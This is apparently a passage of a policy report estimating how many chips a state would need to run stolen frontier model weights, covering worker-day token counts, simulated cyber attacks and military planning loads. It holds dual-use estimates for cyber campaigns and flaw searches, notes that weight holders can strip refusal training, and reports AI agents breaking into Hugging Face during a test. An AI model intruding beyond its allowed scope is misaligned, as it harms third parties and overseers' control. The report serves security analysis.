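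In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation. That is about 10,000 H100e at Epoch AI's rate of 2.53 H100e per GB200. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that such a fleet running only V4 Pro could process 6.9 trillion input and output tokens a day in theory, and 3.1 to 4.8 trillion after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. The lower range works out to 310 to 480 million tokens per H100e per day. DeepSeek's 2025 fleet handled 428 million, which lends the estimate some support, although Cunningham's figures come from modeling the hardware and the workloads differ.

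He also estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT but only 2.9 to 3.3 times its inference output. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, an Ascend 950DT counts as 0.5 H100e by arithmetic speed but does the inference work of about 0.8 H100e. Counting in H100e would therefore understate a Huawei fleet's capacity to run a stolen model.

### How many tokens make a worker-day

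Judging a state's needs from token rates requires an estimate of how many tokens a day's work takes. Epoch AI made one in October 2025, in what it called a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks its models could already do.

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate OpenAI's whole fleet at 1.1 million H100e, with about 480,000 (44%) running models for users. Assuming the chips achieved 5% to 30% of their stated speed, it calculated about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was closed, so Epoch AI guessed that it had 50 to 300 billion active parameters and needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. On those assumptions, the fleet could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

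An estimate from usage data was similar. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. If each message used 4,000 tokens, and software developers who pay for direct access added another quarter to that total, the result was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's median estimate, which combined the two approaches, was 19 trillion.

It then estimated the tokens in a worker-day in two ways:

- People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If one of GPT-5's tokens were worth one of these, 19 trillion would replace about 80 million workers.
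- METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, so an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The combined median was 7 million digital workers, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

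The METR range deserves more weight here because it comes from a model doing tasks, while the other method equates a model's tokens with human thoughts. However, the tasks all involved software, and Epoch AI notes that the ratio varies by type of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

An older method divides the fleet's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, usually 10¹⁵ operations a second. It gives a much lower answer, about 100,000 workers, which is below Epoch AI's interval. But nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, or whether a model needs as many to do the same job, so this result seems a poor reason to revise the METR-based range.

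### Output of the four fleet sizes

Epoch AI's median estimates of 19 trillion tokens a day and 480,000 H100e work out to about 40 million tokens per H100e per day, or 460 per second. The table multiplies this rate by the four reference fleet sizes, and its last column scales Epoch AI's 90% interval the same way. Epoch AI itself makes no such estimate for small fleets.

| Fleet | Tokens a day | Worker-days a day, at 0.8 to 8 million tokens each | Epoch AI's 90% interval, scaled |
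|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 640 million | 80 to 800 | 13 to 10,000 |
| 1,000 H100e | 40 billion | 5,000 to 50,000 | 830 to 630,000 |
| 10,000 H100e | 400 billion | 50,000 to 500,000 | 8,300 to 6.3 million |
| 100,000 H100e | 4 trillion | 500,000 to 5 million | 83,000 to 63 million |

DeepSeek's fleet generated 93 million tokens per chip per day, more than twice the table's rate of 40 million. A gap of roughly that size would be expected if GPT-5 has more active parameters than DeepSeek's 37 billion. The 10²⁵ operations a day that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI are about 12% of what 480,000 H100s could do at 8-bit precision, close to DeepSeek's 10%. The table's rate therefore looks plausible for a model of GPT-5's presumed size.

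Epoch AI's later data suggest a somewhat lower rate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's computing power went to inference in 2025, or 870,000 H100e at the end of the year. Much of the increase from October's 480,000 is probably real, because OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Projecting the new figure back to October at that pace gives around 650,000 H100e for inference and a rate of 29 million tokens per H100e. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, which may equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI thinks its figures leave these chips out, so the rate is lower still if they produced some of the 19 trillion tokens. Both corrections are much smaller than the tenfold range in tokens per worker-day.

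The reference fleets are modest compared with those of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, six times as many as the largest fleet in the table. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to grow about fourfold again in 2026.

### Small fleets and larger models

The table's first row is the least reliable, because large fleets run mixture-of-experts models more efficiently than small fleets do. Aleph Alpha points out that spreading the work of fetching the weights takes many more simultaneous requests with these models than with a model whose weights are all active. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) describes how to solve this by distributing the experts over a large pool of chips and batching the requests for each expert.

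The number of chips in the pool greatly affects how fast DeepSeek V3 can serve each agent. On sixteen H100s, each chip holds 42 GB of the model's 8-bit weights. Once enough agents are running to use every expert, each chip has to fetch all of those weights at every step, which takes about 47 milliseconds, or 52 with the fixed delay. That limits each agent to about 19 tokens a second even before the chips read any caches, which is already slower than DeepSeek's service. On 96 H100s, each chip holds 7 GB and fetches it in 8 milliseconds, leaving most of each step for reading the agents' caches. A small cluster could recover some speed with 4-bit weights or speculative decoding, but a large one can use those as well.

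A state could easily keep sixteen chips busy by queuing work, but they lack the memory to hold many agents alongside the model's weights. By the earlier formulas, sixteen chips running a trillion-parameter model at 4-bit would each produce about 60% as much as a chip in a very large pool. The loss grows as the weights fill more of the memory, and a model above 2.56 trillion parameters doesn't fit at all. The estimate of 80 to 800 worker-days is therefore optimistic for a cluster at the MIRI threshold, and the actual figure may be zero for the largest closed models.

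The best models of 2026 are probably bigger than GPT-5, so every fleet would serve them at a lower rate. Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Cunningham. Quilici and colleagues place it in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models and use it as a stand-in for them. Kimi K3 is too big for a single server of eight B200s.

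The 10-trillion-parameter example in the previous section produced 175 output tokens a second per chip, or 15 million a day. At that rate, 10,000 H100e would deliver 150 billion tokens a day, or 19,000 to 190,000 worker-days, before allowing for idle time. Better model designs would raise output. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 compresses its cache to about a fiftieth of the size at a million tokens of context. A closed model may have a similar design. The number of tokens in a worker-day may also have changed, since Epoch AI's range comes from GPT-5 and its successors take on longer tasks.

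### If better answers take more computing

Forethought's scenario, in which each task comes to need a hundred times as much computing, would also reduce the number of worker-days. Its author, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, points out in his report for GovAI that the same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Running the original number of copies at a hundredth of the speed would produce the same amount of work per day.

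If the same work took a hundred times as much inference, as in Ord's hypothetical, the 10,000 H100e fleet would deliver 500 to 5,000 worker-days instead of 50,000 to 500,000. A state would need 100,000 H100e to do what 1,000 did before, which would make the weights less worth stealing. However, Ord cites research suggesting that the gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and they are largest on work with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

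Ord also makes an exception for an actor that needs only a few hard tasks solved, such as someone seeking information on chemical or biological weapons. That actor doesn't need many copies, and extra inference may raise a model it can steal to a level it couldn't otherwise reach, which could make theft more dangerous. In the table, a fleet of 1,000 H100e produces 40 billion tokens a day, so it could use 800 million tokens on each of fifty problems, a hundred times the upper estimate for a worker-day.

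A state can also vary how much computing it uses per task. Ord notes that an operator could use a thousand times as much computing on a hard mathematical problem as on a simple question, whereas a bigger model needs more computing for every task. An intelligence service could use little computing on routine work and save the heavy computing for tasks its AI agents can't otherwise complete. Its output would fall a hundredfold only if every task needed the extra computing.

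### Running the model without the developer's software

The rates so far come from systems that engineers had time to tune to a model. The engineers wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of the calculation on a particular chip, and worked out how to divide the model among many chips. A thief who takes only the weights must repeat this work, though free programs such as vLLM and SGLang provide much of it.

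Outsiders can quickly match the performance of a published design that runs on common chips. Two months after DeepSeek described its system, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported matching its performance using SGLang on 96 H100s. Servers that read prompts handled 52,300 tokens a second, and servers that wrote output produced 22,300. vLLM later reported a sustained 2,200 tokens a second per H200 in tests close to real use. But these teams had DeepSeek's own explanation to work from, and many engineers outside the company were working on the same problem.

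The first weeks of DeepSeek V4 give a better idea of what a thief might face. Shan and colleagues measured the model from the day of its release in April 2026, when public software was barely adapted to it. On Nvidia's B200, output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold in six weeks through software alone, and on the B300 it tripled in less than a week. On AMD's MI355X, the model at first generated only one or two tokens a second for each user. AMD's engineers improved its throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mostly by replacing slow general-purpose code with kernels written for the chip. AMD's own serving program could at first handle only one request at a time, which would be unworkable for a state that wanted to run thousands of agents.

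Old chips may never get that attention. H100s and H200s ran Kimi K3 badly in August 2026, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes partly to the model's size and partly to nobody working on the problem. K3 needed kernels written for those chips and a way to split the model across 32 of the chips, and neither existed. Even on the newer B200, K3 was slow until vLLM could combine speculative decoding with the method that spread the model across several servers.

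A state with good engineers and recent Nvidia chips would perhaps get a third to a half of the developer's rate in the first months, and most of it later. This is a guess based on these cases. At a third of the developer's rate, 10,000 H100e would deliver about 17,000 to 170,000 worker-days. The state can also keep its chips busier than a company with impatient customers can, because it can queue work overnight and accept slow replies.

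The shortfall could be far larger on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for them, and Huawei had its software ready when the model was released, but no one will have done that work for a closed American model. Stealing the developer's serving software along with the weights would help only if the thief had similar chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, and kernels written for those chips don't run on Nvidia's or Huawei's.

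Mistakes can also go unnoticed. Nvidia's serving program couldn't handle the width of V4 Pro's layers and stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised the error, and for more than a week the program produced invalid text without crashing. A thief could catch a fault like this by asking the developer's public service the same questions and comparing the answers, provided the developer had released the model.

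## Cyber operations: evidence from tests and incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, records how many tokens a model uses in each simulated attack. Those records and the token rates of real serving fleets together give a rough idea of how many chips a cyber operation needs.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) modelled on a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, ending in control of the whole network, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

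Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also solved a second range, built around industrial equipment, that the earlier version had failed to solve.

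Larger token budgets raise success rates, but with diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. About 8% of its tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of five models were still making progress on The Last Ones at the 100-million-token limit. The oldest model had stalled, and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average. A state with that version would probably gain little by raising the limit on a similar network.

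The diminishing returns also affect how a state should divide its tokens among attempts. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On average, the short attempts would use 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred similar targets should therefore make many short attempts, but one who wants a particular network may need long ones.

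### One attempt in H100e-days

An H100e-day is the work of one H100e running for a day. At the fleet average of 40 million output tokens per H100e per day, 100 million tokens take 2.5 H100e-days. This estimate is probably too high, because AISI's limit covers input as well as output, and most of an agent's input is cached.

Prices support this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million tokens. An early estimate for Mythos Preview was $12,500 an attempt, but Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this figure assumes the output price of $125 per million for every token, five times the input price.

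A better rate for this work counts both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. DeepSeek's fleet in 2025 and the H200s in SemiAnalysis's tests of coding agents both processed roughly 200 to 500 million tokens per H100e per day, so one attempt would take 0.2 to 0.5 H100e-days. Mythos Preview may need more computing per token than the models behind those figures. The estimate of 2.5 H100e-days is a reasonable cautious figure because it allows for at least five times as much computing per token.

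| Work | Tokens, at most | H100e-days if all tokens were output | H100e-days if most were input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at The Last Ones | 100 million | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| One success, newer Mythos Preview (6 in 10) | 167 million | 4.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| One success, first Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 (3 in 10) | 333 million | 8.3 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| One success, Kimi K3 (1 in 10) | 1 billion | 25 | 2 to 5 |

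The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anyone can download K3, so a state with spare chips could use it instead of stealing a model, and make more attempts. But extra attempts don't always close the gap with the best closed models. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, those models achieved the most severe result in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

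AISI's shorter tests provide a check on the number of tokens in a worker-day. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that AISI rates at eight hours or more, using at most 2.5 million tokens on each, which is within the range of 0.8 to 8 million from METR's software tasks. The Last Ones takes up to 40 million tokens per eight hours of expert work, but only about 1.25 million of those would be output if agents read 31 tokens for each one they write, as GPT-6 Astra did in Artificial Analysis's tests.

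### A better-defended network

The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no active defenders, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers planted a route through the network. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with separate networks for company business, administration and research, automated protection on the machines, and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

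The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). That is 1.8 H100e-days if all the tokens are counted at the output rate, or 0.15 to 0.4 if most were input. Most almost certainly were input, since the run averaged about 1,300 tokens a second and Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra writing only 37 a second. The harder network thus took no more computing than the easy one, because the model was better. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

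The result says less about a real defended network than it may seem to. Help Net Security lists AISI's own caveats:

- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- AISI had switched off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.
- A configuration error let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.
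- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, on which most organisations rely.

AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. A paying customer could not realistically do this, but a thief often could, because anyone who holds the weights can often reverse a model's training to refuse requests, as AISI notes of open models.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. The token counts are therefore probably a fair guide to attacks on ordinary organisations but a poor one to attacks on a defence ministry.

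Suppose that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds against a watched network. At a cautious estimate of 2.5 H100e-days per attempt, a success would take 250 H100e-days, or six hours on 1,000 H100e. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a defender who notices an early attempt may well close the route that later attempts would have used.

### Searching software for flaws

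A state could also use a stolen model to find unknown flaws in widely used software and keep them for later operations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched for such flaws to get them fixed. The model first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain a vulnerability. Each agent was then given a copy of the program, usually with a different file to concentrate on, and asked to find a vulnerability. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

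About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program for processing video, cost about $10,000.

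If Anthropic paid $2 an hour for a chip, the rate DeepSeek assumed, $20,000 would cover 417 H100e-days and $10,000 about 208. Both figures are very likely too high, because a list price also covers the developer's research, staff and profit. Assuming the $20,000 is at Mythos Preview's list price, spending it all on output would buy 160 million tokens, or 4 H100e-days of work at the fleet average. Spending it all on cached input at a 90% discount would buy 8 billion tokens, or 16 to 40 H100e-days. The true figure for OpenBSD is probably between 4 and 40 H100e-days, a tenth or less of the 417 calculated from the chip price.

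Comparing models also shows that price is a poor guide to the hardware needed. According to AISI, the 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At $2 an hour, $1.19 pays for 36 minutes on an H100, which would have to process about 47,000 tokens a second to finish in that time. SemiAnalysis's highest figure for V4 Pro was about 5,500 tokens a second on the H200, a better chip for this work. An estimate of an H100 fleet based on list prices can therefore be too low as well as too high.

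In a broader Anthropic test, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and took complete control of the program in ten cases. At $20 a run, the average for OpenBSD, all 7,000 runs would have cost $140,000, or 28 to 280 H100e-days by the same token conversion. This search was much shallower than the OpenBSD one, with about seven runs per project instead of a thousand.

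### How many agents an attack uses

Tests count tokens per attempt, but a campaign has many agents working at once. Two incidents give some idea of the number.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The model did most of the work, people stepped in at a handful of decisions, and at the busiest times the model received several requests a second. Serving five requests a second would keep roughly 80 to 180 H200s busy if each request were as long as the median request in SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions. The attackers' requests may have been much shorter, so this estimate is closer to an upper limit than an average.

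The second incident involved far more agents but no state. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR and OpenAI reported in August that about 1,200 agents were running and some 700 took part. The attack's size reflects how many agents OpenAI happened to be testing, and a smaller group might have managed the same intrusion.

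If each of the 1,200 agents generates 50 to 100 tokens a second, together they generate 60,000 to 120,000 tokens a second. At the fleet average of 460 tokens a second per H100e, that takes about 130 to 260 H100e. The 700 participants alone would need about 76 to 152.

The assumed speed is high. GPT-6 Astra's 37 tokens a second would reduce the requirement to 97 H100e, and agents also spend time waiting for their tools. On the other hand, the fleet average comes mostly from chat users, whose requests take up less memory than an agent's long session. Other evidence gives these estimates for 1,200 agents:

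| Basis | Chips for 1,200 agents |
|---|---|
| Fleet average, 50 to 100 tokens a second each | 130 to 260 H100e |
| SemiAnalysis's coding sessions on H200s, nine per chip | 133 H200s |
| SemiAnalysis's coding sessions on H200s, three per chip | 400 H200s |
| Memory for 128,000 tokens each, Mistral Large 4 | 128 H100s |
| Memory for 128,000 tokens each, 10-trillion-parameter model | 384 H100s |

These methods are partly independent and agree within a factor of about three, so a range of 130 to 400 H100e seems fair. An attacker who insists on speed and has only old chips would need far more, though an intruder with weeks to work has little reason to do so. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek R1, throughput was 23 tokens a second per H100 when each user received 99 tokens a second. At that rate, 1,200 agents would need more than 5,000 H100s.

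More recent attacks are harder to convert into estimates of computing power. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

### Three levels of effort

A single operation against one company network takes only a few H100e-days, so the size of the fleet depends on how many chips are needed to load the model and serve a useful number of agents. This ranges from 16 H100s for a model with 1 trillion parameters to 128 for one with 10 trillion.

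If a standing campaign runs 1,200 agents around the clock, it would take 130 to 400 H100e. Another estimate starts from the number of attempts. A hundred a day, each as long as the limit on The Last Ones, would take 250 H100e at the cautious rate. That is 36,500 attempts a year, which would be a very large campaign. By comparison, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

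The largest job would be searching much of the world's important software. Suppose this means 10,000 programs, ten times the number of projects in Anthropic's broad test, each searched as thoroughly as OpenBSD. At 4 to 40 H100e-days per program, this would take 40,000 to 400,000 H100e-days, or about 450 to 4,400 H100e for three months. The number of programs is a guess, and most programs are much smaller than an operating system.

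A state without the developer's software might at first get only a third as much output from each chip as the developer does, so the last column of the table triples the two estimates that depend on throughput.

| Level of effort | H100e with well-adapted software | H100e at a third of the output |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 16 to 128, set by memory | 16 to 128 |
| Standing campaign of 1,200 agents | 130 to 400 | 400 to 1,200 |
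| Search of 10,000 programs in three months | 450 to 4,400 | 1,300 to 13,000 |

On the reference scale, a single operation needs 16 H100e or somewhat more, a standing campaign about 1,000, and the software search up to about 10,000. Only a single operation could stay under the 16 H100e threshold in the MIRI draft, and only if the model fits on that much hardware. A fleet of 100,000 H100e would finish the search in less than two weeks even at a third of the normal output, so cyber operations alone probably would not justify a fleet that large.

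The estimate for the standing campaign is the firmest of the three, because several kinds of measurement support it. The estimate for the search could be too low by a factor of ten if the real cost per run was closer to the list price. It could also be too high, since McFadyen and colleagues found that later models used significantly fewer output tokens on the cyber tasks they could solve.

### Limits other than chips

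A model must be able to reach a network to attack it. Both ranges that Mythos Preview solved begin after someone has gained access, so their token counts leave out the first stage of a real operation. In Zero Energy, the model started outside, but the configuration error helped it. A state may also need people to recruit an insider or get equipment into a building. Organisations can make access harder by taking old systems off the internet, as Haigh advises.

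Human review slows defenders more than attackers. Anthropic pays professionals to check each serious report before sending it to the software's maintainers. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, the reviewers had checked 198 reports, out of thousands of flaws the model had rated as serious. They agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases. Attackers can test a flaw on their own copy of the program and discard it if it doesn't work. They still need people to choose targets, judge whether an operation is worth the risk of discovery, and read what the agents collect, and a thousand more chips would increase that work.

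Flaws also lose their value once someone fixes them. By April 2026, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, which would leave an attacker plenty of time. But defenders can run the same search, and Anthropic gave its partners early access to the model so they could. The NCSC now urges organisations to deal with known weaknesses within hours. If they do, a state would have to keep searching new versions of the software beyond the first three months to replace the flaws it loses.

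## Military planning: evidence from deployments

The fullest public record of language models in military planning comes from the United States, which used them in its air war against Iran in 2026. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir that shows intelligence and the positions of forces on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes two kinds of AI in the system. Computer-vision models find objects such as vehicles in drone video and satellite images. Large language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns in thousands of those detections and suggest courses of action. A state that stole a language model's weights would not get the computer-vision models.

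Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Its use has since spread to slower work, including logistics, readiness, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through Maven.

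About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for everyday work, had 1.7 million users in July (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*) and more than 2 million in a single week in September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

The Pentagon has published token counts for Maven but not for GenAI.mil, and chip counts for neither. *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn't* (Weisberger, 2026) reports, quoting an Army email, that a supply of "unlimited" tokens announced in May had run out by mid-June. The article puts the annual supply at 100 million tokens, which is AISI's limit for a single simulated cyber attack. The shortage seems real, but the figure is probably wrong, so this report does not use it.

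China's armed forces publish no comparable figures for users, tokens or chips, so the estimates below are based on American use. This may be a poor guide to a state with a different staff system or less data to analyse.

### Maven's tokens in H100e

There are two useful token counts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a court statement in June that Maven's users process nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or up to 6 million pages (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). The other count is a peak of about 20 billion tokens in one day during the war, which a Pentagon spokesperson gave to Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026).

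The table converts both at the rates used for cyber operations, which are 40 million tokens per H100e per day if all of them were output and 200 to 500 million if most were input.

| Maven's load | Tokens a day | H100e if all tokens were output | H100e if most were input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-secret network, June 2026 | 2 billion | 50 | 4 to 10 |
| Busiest day of the Iran war | 20 billion | 500 | 40 to 100 |

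About 500 H100e, running evenly through the day, could probably have handled the language-model work of a campaign that struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. This estimate excludes the computer-vision models, whose computing the Pentagon hasn't disclosed. It also doesn't account for the minimum hardware needed to load the model and run a useful number of agents, which was 128 H100s for the 10-trillion-parameter example.

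Past use may understate how much military staff would use AI if they had more hardware and better tools. One official said that GenAI.mil couldn't be connected to other programs or to an email inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Another, James Mazol, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges because classified work needs secure data centres (quoted in Harper).

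### Sizing the fleet for the worst day

A staff choosing targets needs results sooner than agents looking for software flaws, whose work can sit in a queue overnight. The targets may move, and the commander has to decide even if the analysis isn't finished. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by RTÉ, said AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours or even days into seconds. A state would lose much of that advantage if its planners had to wait for free chips.

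Suppose a fleet can process 5 billion tokens a day, just enough for the ordinary load, and a crisis raises demand to 15 billion. After one day, 10 billion tokens of work are still waiting. Even if demand then falls back to 5 billion, the fleet never clears the backlog, because it has no spare capacity. To keep up with crisis demand, the fleet would have to be three times as large, and two thirds of it would sit idle on an ordinary day.

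It is hard to say how high the peak would be. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026), about three times the average of roughly 340 a day over the 38 days. Maven's peak of 20 billion tokens was ten times the later figure for the top-secret network, but the two counts may cover different networks. Breaking Defense also reports that peak daily use rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level. Much of that increase probably came from new users and new uses, which a state could plan for before a war. The estimates below use a peak-to-average ratio of three, with ten as a high case.

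A state could keep fewer chips idle by using them for other work in quiet times, as DeepSeek does when it moves servers to research at night. For example, the chips could search for software flaws until a crisis began, when planners would take them back. This works less well if the chips sit on separate secure networks. Mazol wants computing power in each priority theatre and in containers near the front, and chips in a container may be of little use to a headquarters elsewhere. A crisis could also bring a surge in cyber operations, which might need the same chips.

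### A headquarters staff of 5,000

For the first workload, assume that 5,000 people use the model all day, that each consumes a million output tokens, and that the busiest day brings three times the usual load:

fleet in H100e = people × tokens per person per day × peak ratio ÷ 40 million

That gives 5,000 × 1 million × 3 ÷ 40 million = 375 H100e. The figure of 1 million tokens is Epoch AI's estimate for an employee at Meta, and it is high compared with current military use. If Maven had 50,000 to 100,000 users on its busiest day, they averaged 200,000 to 400,000 tokens each, including input.

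The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Range | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Size of staff | 3,000 to 8,000 people | 225 to 600 H100e |
| Tokens per person per day | 250,000 to 25 million | 94 to 9,400 H100e |
| Peak ratio | 1 to 10 | 125 to 1,250 H100e |
| Speed of each session | twice as fast, at a quarter of the output per chip | 1,500 H100e |

The estimate depends far more on tokens per person than on any other input. The low value is Breaking Defense's figure for a heavy individual user, and the high value is the number of tokens that the reported daily budget of some Apple engineers would buy at Kimi K2.6's prices. An officer who asks questions and reads the answers would use close to the low value. One who has several agents drafting and checking plans all day could use close to the high value, though few staff officers could review that much output.

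The last row uses the earlier trade-off between speed and output for sixteen H100s. The state could lose less output by giving fast sessions only to the people who need them. Stanley told Harper's conference that the department also has to plan supplies for a war of 90 to 180 days. That planning can run in slower sessions.

Giving everyone access to the model would take many more chips. Two million people, about as many as used GenAI.mil in one week, would need 50,000 H100e if each used a million tokens a day, even without a reserve for peaks. But a state has little reason to use a stolen model for tasks like summarising regulations and drafting emails, which an open-weight model can do.

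### A continuous flow of intercepts, reports and images

In the second workload, the model reads all incoming intelligence, flags what matters and links it to earlier reports. The compute needed therefore depends on the number of items rather than the number of users. Intelligence agencies don't publish how much they collect, so the figure used here, 2 million items a day, is a guess. A page is about 330 tokens by Stanley's figures, so a three-page report is about 1,000. The estimate allows 10,000 tokens per item to cover the report, background material and the model's notes.

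Most of the processing would be reading input, but each item is new, so caching earlier text would save less computation than it does for a coding agent. The low end of the mixed rate, 200 million tokens per H100e per day, therefore seems reasonable. With the same peak ratio of 3, the required fleet is 2 million × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 200 million = 300 H100e.

| Assumption changed | Range | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
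| Items per day | 500,000 to 10 million | 75 to 1,500 H100e |
| Tokens per item | 1,000 to 100,000 | 30 to 3,000 H100e |
| Peak ratio | 1 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 H100e |
| Tokens per H100e per day | 500 million to 110 million | 120 to 550 H100e |

The 10-trillion-parameter example with almost entirely new input has the slowest rate. The number of tokens per item again makes the largest difference. Reading an intercept once takes few tokens, but an agent that searches the archives for every name in it could use a hundred times as many. An agency would probably read every intercept once and investigate only a small share further.

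This estimate includes images only as short written descriptions from separate vision models, which is roughly how Maven works. Replacing the human viewers with a language model would take far more computing power. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. If those are working years of 235 days, that is about 20,000 worker-days, which would require 400 to 4,000 H100e using the range of tokens per worker-day from METR's software tasks. This is only a rough indication, because a model may need far fewer tokens to review images than to program.

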